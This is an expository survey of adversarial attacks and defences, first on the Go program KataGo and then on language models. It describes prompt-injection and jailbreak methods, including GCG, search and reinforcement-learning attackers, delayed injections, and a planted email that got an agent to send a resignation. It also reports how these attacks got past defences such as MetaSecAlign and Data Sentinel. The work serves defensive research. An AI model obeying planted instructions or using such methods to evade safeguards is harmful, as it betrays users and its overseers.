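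This attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. If the players take each colour equally often, no opponent can win more than half its games against an unexploitable program. A best response to KataGo at 4,096 visits therefore exceeds that limit by at least 47 percentage points.

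The attacker plays ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. People can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

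### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker won no games against the December 2023 version.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the original KataGo and its attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The final version lost no more than a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against.

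The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained the transformer by self-play, without any attack positions, until it played at the level of top professionals. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the same attacker won only 3.5% and 6.1% of games against two older convolutional programs, and people have beaten both with cyclic attacks.

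Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each finished defence. The next table gives the attackers' win rates in percent at three levels of search by the defender. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. "New training" excludes the compute used to train the older attacker that each new one started from, and "total training" includes it.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | New training (GPU-days) | Total training (% of defender's) |
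|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – | 1,697 | 6 |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65 | 27 | 1,098 | 13 |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75 | 56 | 293 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the previous round's attacker | – | 59 | 42 | 1,005 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the original attacker | 91 | 5 | – | 211 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early version of the original | 81 | 4 | – | 1,237 | 5 |
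| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78 | 409 | 467 |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing in time.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December version to the training games. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. A new cyclic attacker then won 75% of its games against the May version. Its extra training took as much computation as ten graphics processors can do in about a month.

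### Known attacks and new ones

In the nine rounds, stopping a known attack was much easier than preventing the next one. KataGo needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round to learn to beat the latest attacker, while the attackers needed between 238 and 1,195 to start winning again. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as KataGo.

Each new version of KataGo could generally still beat earlier attackers, because games against them stayed in its training data. The attackers also generally kept their ability to beat earlier versions of KataGo. The contest therefore didn't cycle the way the spam contest did.

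Three of the defended versions appeared much more robust than the others because the attackers trained against them did badly. But the ninth attacker later beat all three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck on mediocre strategies. A designer who stopped after one of those rounds would have overestimated the defence because the attacker was weak. The weak attackers also gave KataGo less to learn from in the following round.

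The successful cyclic attacks differ in the ring's size, position and contents. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can still defend against them almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had met in training but did not learn a defence that works against rings in general.

The repeated training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both versions at 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of games against the final defended version. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental conflict between robustness and ordinary strength. If so, better training should avoid this loss, and the researchers had switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the experiment simple.

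### Why the weakness persists

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer's defeats show that convolution can't be the whole explanation, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect self-play, because training only against an equal opponent may give a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

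*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that complicates both explanations. The researchers trained two small networks, one convolutional and one mixing convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Each network then played the original attacker from 24 openings in which a ring had already begun to form. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

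Architecture therefore seems to matter, at least against this attack. The convolutional network's losses also suggest that a program can acquire the weakness without self-play. Large rings may be rare in both human games and self-play, so that neither kind of training teaches a network much about them, which would fit both studies. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so its lower loss rate shows only that it resists the known attack better.

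Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Since finding attacks took most of the computation, they recommend developing faster ways to find varied ones. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies, or updating the defence while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

### Making attacks more expensive

A defence that can be beaten may still be useful if training an attacker to beat it takes enough computation. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games and uses no more computation per move than the defender. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because another attack may need less training.

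To win 50% of games, an attacker needs no more compute than the defender's training used, since it could train an equally good program in the same way. The attack on the transformer used far more, 467% of the defender's training compute, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, about a quarter of what the original attacker used. The result is good evidence that the transformer has the weakness, but it doesn't show that the weakness can be found with little compute.

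There is some evidence that training a Go program against attacks increases the computation needed to beat it. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a KataGo trained on attack positions than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more of this training would make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the team behind the three defences, also reports that new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. After the nine rounds, two attackers trained without access to the intermediate versions won 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the undefended program.

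It is hard to know how much safety these figures imply. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high levels of search, so a stalled attacker may still improve. The ninth-round attacker also won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the defended program still had weaknesses at high levels of search.

A more basic problem is that an attack can be easier to use than to find. Pelrine imitated the attack on the May 2024 version and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Attacks can also work against other versions without human help. The ninth-round attacker won 36% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that version.

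Making attacks more difficult therefore helps most when each attacker has to find a new weakness, or when the defender can repair a weakness soon after its first use. KataGo's developer can make such repairs fairly easily once he has examples of an attack. This approach would help much less in a system where even a few failures are unacceptable.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to change since these tests. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a match against it and won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game he protected his lead with a long standard opening and careful endgame play, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of how it handles cyclic attacks.

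A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing in a messy, foolish-looking way (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”*, 2026). That sounds like the known weakness, but he was speaking generally, not reporting a test of a current KataGo network.

KataGo also released new transformer-based networks in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they play much better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. There is little reason to assume that the new architecture has removed the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer also played at a professional level and still lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

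## Language-model defences retested with adaptive attacks

A Go attacker can make only legal moves, but an attacker can send a language model any text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help with something harmful. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which an attacker put instructions in the title of an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's program.

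Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and must infer from the wording which parts to follow.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

PGD relies on making small changes to pixel values. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. A replacement may change the model's behaviour completely or not at all, so the slope of the loss is a poor guide to which replacements will work. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

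The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests them. Nasr and colleagues say it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token string. A typical PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image takes 20 steps. GCG's strings also tend to be gibberish, which a simple filter can catch.

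With text, however, attackers can also have a second language model write and revise attacks, or write them by hand. PGD alters images better than any person can by hand, but expert jailbreakers routinely beat the automated methods on language models. A designer who trains or tests a defence against an automated attack therefore has little reason to assume that it is close to the strongest possible attack.

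### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve language-model defences, much as some of the same researchers had earlier retested defences for image classifiers. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks.
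- Training defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers is for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are for prompt injection.
- Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. The four tested were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test. Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text distracts a second model from a simple task. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any action that appears in both runs.

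The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. They used GCG only against RPO. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model got five tries at each case in each of 32 sessions, and training reinforced the highest-scoring tries. In their search attack, a language model revised earlier attempts to produce eight variants at a time, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 tries. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

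The attackers had different levels of access. GCG needs the model's weights. The reinforcement learning attacker learned from the model's output probabilities and received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The search attacker used the system's outputs and, if there was a filter, its confidence score. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was running.

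Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, calendars, chat and travel bookings. The next table compares a fixed attack template with the search attack on two underlying models. All figures are percentages, and the second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence added | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Fixed attack, MetaSecAlign | Search attack, MetaSecAlign |
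|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 4 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 6 | 94 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 4 | 95 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 4 | 82 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 64 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 84 |

Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against the two prompting defences rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to over 95% under adaptive ones. The 1% is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign alone held the fixed attack to 5%, and Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack on Gemini, so the low figure is mostly due to MetaSecAlign. The search attack succeeded almost every time against Spotlighting with either MetaSecAlign or Gemini.

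MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard resisted the search attack best, limiting its success rate to 71% on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a filter. On a third model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without an added defence, while the search attack succeeded 47–81% of the time.

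The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

The retest left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the attacks would fail against these defences because planted text can't change the plan. However, such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

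### People and automated attackers

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since it counts a success by any of the participants, who had many different ideas, but only one run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about as well as one run of the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

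Automated attackers have since improved. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised new algorithms for finding attack strings. The agents developed these algorithms on unrelated models and for a different task, yet the best one succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after tuning. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants can read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence by up to 50–60%.

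### Stored attacks and attacks made during training

StruQ and MetaSecAlign put untrusted material in a separate, labelled part of the model's input and train the model to ignore any instructions there. MetaSecAlign's training attacks follow a fixed template, which takes an ordinary request with accompanying data and inserts an instruction from another example at the start or end of the data. The model is trained to prefer an answer to the original request.

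Circuit Breakers, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains a model so that its internal representations change sharply when it begins a harmful answer, which disrupts the answer. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate by altering the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts, so they are much easier to search than text. An attacker who can only send text can't set them directly, and Schwinn warned that the result might not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks, but Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% using only text.

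Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of all three training defences by comparison with image classifiers. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks, whether collected in advance or produced by a weak method, learns to resist only those attacks. They report that the only training to produce meaningful robustness has been the kind Mądry and colleagues used, which optimises new attacks inside the training loop. Even then, the model resists only the kinds of attack that the training searched over.

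Training on stored attacks does provide some protection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that MetaSecAlign kept the success rate of template attacks at or near zero. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) showed that this protection was narrow by testing planted instructions that lie dormant until the user's next message. MetaSecAlign stopped every attack that took effect immediately, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. By the time a delayed instruction took effect, it was part of the conversation history and the new message came from the trusted user. The training didn't include this situation, so the coverage condition failed and the attack didn't need to be especially strong.

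*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested attack strength more directly by training an attacking model on 100 question-answering examples and trying it on 13 benchmarks against a smaller MetaSecAlign with 8 billion parameters. Fixed attacks succeeded 4–7% of the time on average, and search attacks 11–21%. An attacker trained with standard reinforcement learning succeeded only 5% of the time, because the defence blocked nearly every attempt and the attacker had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers then changed the training to keep the attacker's attempts varied and to learn more from each rare success. The resulting attacker succeeded 87% of the time on a single attempt and almost always within ten.

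A designer who tested MetaSecAlign with standard reinforcement learning could truthfully have reported that it withstood an adaptive attack. Success rates vary a good deal between retests because they depend on which adaptive attack is used. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested several defences using a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. This gap is much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found.

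### A reply from the designers of StruQ and MetaSecAlign

Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's designers, also worked on the retest that broke it. In October 2026, he and other designers of the two defences accepted in *SecPO* that adaptive attacks succeed against MetaSecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attributed this to the weak attacks used in training and to the loss function.

MetaSecAlign's loss, direct preference optimisation or DPO, is

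−log σ(β log [π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

*x* is an input containing an injection, y₁ is the answer to the user's request and y₂ is the attacker's answer. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each answer, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss therefore measures improvement over the original model, which is easily fooled. If the original model gives the attacker's answer 100 times the probability of the user's, a trained model that gives both answers equal probability has improved that ratio a hundredfold. Its loss is already low, although it may still give the attacker's answer half the time.

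SecPO, the new loss, replaces *x* in π₀ with the same input without the injection. If the original model favours the right answer by 1,000 to 1 on that clean input, a trained model that is evenly split now has odds a thousand times lower than its target.

To make stronger training attacks, Chen and colleagues had a language model revise each attack over 30 rounds, with eight variants per round, against the current version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then reused the results to train a larger Qwen model. The next table gives success rates in percent for three attacks they kept out of training: an evolutionary search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, a tree search, and Yin and colleagues' trained attacker.

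| Model | Training | Evolutionary search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | MetaSecAlign | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| | Attacks made in the loop, DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| | Attacks made in the loop, SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, 27B | MetaSecAlign | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| | Stored Llama attacks, DPO | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| | Stored Llama attacks, SecPO | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

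These results support Nasr and colleagues' view that weak training attacks were a large part of the problem. They also suggest that stored attacks and attacks made in the loop differ less than they seemed to. Training on stored attacks protected the Qwen model well, although nobody had optimised those attacks against it. How hard someone has searched for an attack may matter more than whether the search took place during training. With DPO, training on attacks made in the loop reduced the success of both searches by more than training on stored attacks did, but the opposite was true for the trained attacker. The two models also differ too much for a clean comparison.

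On AgentDojo, the evolutionary search succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases against the new Qwen model, compared with 78.8% against the MetaSecAlign version and 81.3% against the original. The new model's average score on six ordinary benchmarks didn't fall. Although it was trained only on text, it never followed the instructions written on images, which succeeded 77–100% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

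The designers ran these tests themselves, as with the 2% result for MetaSecAlign, but this time the attacks were adaptive and included the kind that had broken their earlier work. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another agent benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task in more than half of the successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

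### Data Sentinel, a min-max defence that failed

Data Sentinel is the awkward case for worst-case training, because its designers did formulate the problem as a game against an adaptive attacker. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, a different team from the one behind PROTECTED, started with a detector that turns a weakness into a test. The detector is a language model with instructions to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains planted instructions, the detector will probably follow them and forget the key, which raises the alarm. The team therefore trained the detector to be more easily distracted. In simplified form, they looked for the detector *g* that achieves

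min_g { E[max_x (−ℓ(k, g(x)) − α ℓ(y, f(x)))] + β E[ℓ(k, g(x₀))] }.

The loss ℓ measures how far a reply is from a target. The attacker picks text *x* that makes the detector return the key *k* and the main model *f* give the attacker's answer *y*. The defender wants the detector to return the key on clean text x₀ but not on the attacker's text. The constants α and β set the weight of each aim.

In the team's tests, Data Sentinel hardly ever flagged clean text and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case it missed 87%.

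Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case. It did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and improved quickly, rather like the Go attacker that stalled for hundreds of GPU-days. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) used handwritten attacks without any optimisation, and Data Sentinel detected only 1–13% of them on six tasks. Data Sentinel's designers had tested a similarly structured attack and detected it nearly every time, which shows that detection can depend heavily on an attack's wording.

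The failure comes from the maximum over *x*. Fidelity doesn't explain it, since the retesters attacked the same detector that the designers had trained, and the formula represents the attacker's goals reasonably well. On paper *x* can be any text, so the set of attacks covers everything and the search for the worst one was too weak. In practice, Liu and colleagues searched only for one string of tokens to place between the host text and the planted instructions, and used the same string for every example. Their default is three rounds of 10 search steps, although they recommend more than 100 based on their own tests. All 500 training examples were summarisation tasks. If the set of attacks is defined by what was searched in practice, coverage failed because that set was too narrow. The results fit this explanation, as Data Sentinel did best when the planted task was summarisation, detecting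 53.5% of Choudhary and colleagues' attacks.

The designers acknowledged that restricting the attack might weaken it, and relied on their tests to show that this didn't matter. Both diagnoses describe the same shortcut of replacing a maximum that nobody could compute with one that was easier to compute.

Choudhary and colleagues think better training wouldn't have helped. The detector has to follow planted instructions to detect them, and the key sits in the same prompt as those instructions. Training the detector to follow instructions more readily therefore gives the attacker more control over its answer. Compared with the untrained detector, Data Sentinel was only about 1% better at catching existing attacks and up to 88% worse at catching their own. If they are right, even the lowest achievable worst-case loss, V(θ*), is too high for any detector of this design to be useful. However,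 their argument is informal, and they didn't try retraining the detector with a thorough search.

One of Data Sentinel's designers, Jinyuan Jia, later worked on *PISmith*, which tested Data Sentinel and six other defences on a small Qwen model. The defences that left the model useful were easy to break, and those that resisted attack also blocked a lot of harmless text.

### How realistic the attackers were

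Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard and MELON each cut the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to zero. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. An attacker who tried once would nearly always fail against MELON, though someone in the contest eventually got through.

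Many of the attacks needed few attempts, although the retest's large attack budgets are another reason to doubt that it predicts real attacks. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Attackers can also make these attempts away from the victim's system. Participants in a separate contest run by Microsoft couldn't see the model's replies and still beat its defences. One winner remarked, in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first". Yin and colleagues' attacker used 15,000 queries in training but then usually succeeded on its first attempt, so locking out users after repeated failures would hardly have slowed it.

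Better defences make attacks more expensive. Chen and colleagues report that their training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost might deter someone who needs a new attack for each of a thousand victims, but probably not someone trying to break into one company's accounts. Their tests also gave the attacker the user's exact request, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

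The attack success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, and some tests were much easier for the attacker. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen word, whereas an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent carry out an action with the right details, such as sending a particular email to a particular address. The success rates of 100% against StruQ and 96% against MetaSecAlign are therefore weak evidence of which model would be safer to use.

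## Language models and web agents trained with an attacker in the loop

Mądry and colleagues' training loop computes a new attack for every image in every batch, which takes 7 gradient steps on CIFAR-10. Doing the same for a language model with full GCG attacks would take about 256,000 queries per example, so designers have looked for training attacks that need less computation. They can stop the text search early, alter the model's internal representations instead of its text, or have a second language model write the attacks.

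### Searching for text during training

R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to resist jailbreaks by running a shortened GCG search inside the training loop. Each training example consists of a harmful request *x*, a refusal *y* and a harmful answer ŷ. GCG looks for a string δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible when added to the request. Training then lowers

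−log p(y|x + δ) + log p(ŷ|x + δ) − log p(y₀|x₀).

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The third uses an ordinary request x₀ with a good answer y₀, because a model trained on the first two alone could do well by refusing everything.

R2D2 saves computation by reusing each string for several training steps, but it still needs a lot. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A single update on a batch of 256 examples takes 26 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

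### Searching over embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings instead, following the gradient much as PGD does with pixels. Their first method, CAT, keeps R2D2's three-part loss. The attack takes 10 steps and moves the embedding of each token in the request by up to 5–10% of the average embedding's length. Each attack requires 20 passes through the model, and R2D2's training as a whole needs about 299 times as much computation as CAT's.

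Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It lowers (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant and

h = log [p(y|x + δ) / p(ŷ|x + δ)] − log [p₀(y|x) / p₀(ŷ|x)].

Here p₀ is the original model, which is given the request without the attack. If β is 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the trained model under attack should favour the refusal e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original does without the attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything. SecPO, the 2026 loss from the designers of MetaSecAlign, likewise gives the original model the clean input.

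The attacks used in this training don't include jailbreaks. Jailbreaks add or replace whole tokens, while the training attack only makes small changes to the embeddings of tokens already in the request. The coverage condition therefore fails, so the worst-case bound is no reason to expect protection against them.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested for it with 40 harmful requests and three attacks: GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks; and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly revises its attempts. Only R2D2 had been trained against any of these attacks, and only against GCG. The next table gives attack success rates in percent and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

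| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7B | Original | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | R2D2 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| | CAT | 97.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 72.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | Original | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(These figures come from a chart. For PAIR on Zephyr, the accompanying text gives 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT.)

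Training on embeddings clearly protected against some text attacks, but the protection was uneven. PAIR succeeded as often against the CAT version of Phi-3 as against the original. On Mistral, CAT cut PAIR's success rate only from 90% to 77.5%, while CAPO cut it to 7.5%. R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack it had trained against, and one other attack, but was much weaker against PAIR, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's strings.

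The added robustness seems to come from the attacks, since running CAPO without them gave none. Training against an attack with a single large step gave about as much robustness as training against one with 10 steps, without the collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers.

### Refusing harmless requests

The R2D2 model refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests. Most of the harmful requests used in training are commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands regardless of content. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. The same mistake made the model less safe as well as less useful, because it answered a politely phrased harmful request that it refused as a command.

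Common tests of usefulness had not revealed this because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user in a chat. Safety tests include that formatting. The R2D2 model refused far more often with it, so testers ran each set of tests in the format that favoured the model.

The ordinary conversations in R2D2's loss were meant to prevent this kind of failure. With CAT, which used the same collection of conversations, Zephyr refused only one harmless request, but Phi-3 refused 14. CAT also lowered Zephyr's score on a test of conversation quality from 7.3 to 5.5 out of 10, and the R2D2 model scored 5.7. In experiments on another model, Gemma, stronger training attacks generally increased robustness but made the model less useful, and at the extreme it was still robust but no longer useful at all.

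### Hardening Gemini

Google DeepMind used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5 to defend it against prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built the training data:

1. Write varied conversations in which the model uses tools, such as email, and has access to private information.
2. Use several automated attacks to find injections that make the model leak that information, then generate thousands more like them.
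3. Produce a safe response to each successful attack by warning the model about it, and keep only responses that carry out the user's request and ignore the attacker's.

Google trained Gemini on examples of attacks and added reinforcement learning. Most of the attacks came from a prepared dataset, so Google searched for new ones mainly between versions of Gemini rather than between training batches.

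Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against the finished model, each for one injection that would work on many users. The next table gives the best injection's success rate on new examples, in percent. TAP and Actor-Critic produce injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
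|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose TAP, which took 2,160 queries to find an injection that worked on nearly every calendar user. Shi and colleagues had also tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against the old model and 18% against the new one. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there.

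Attacks optimised against a defence don't always beat those made for the undefended model, however. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, each with three attacks, and in 8 of the 24 combinations the injections made for the undefended model worked better. They suspect that the defences made the search for attacks harder without removing the weakness, much as obfuscated gradients do in image classifiers. A tester should therefore try both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the more successful one.

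In the calendar test, a simple written warning placed after the untrusted text reduced TAP's success rate more than the training did, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it would also hinder users who want to share some. Shi and colleagues think it probably works better in their simple tests than it would against more complicated attacks.

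They reject the idea that adversarial training always makes a model less useful, pointing out that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. That is encouraging, but the leaderboard doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the training.

### Learned attackers and product tests

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Before settling on an injection, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so the internal attacker should have an advantage over them. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed.

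The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, and Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful injections. The account is therefore good evidence that a learned attacker can find new weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much the training helps.

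Anthropic has published more figures in the system cards for its models. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 when operating a computer. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would be enough to succeed about 95% of the time, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

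Later models resisted attacks better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with the product's safeguards on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

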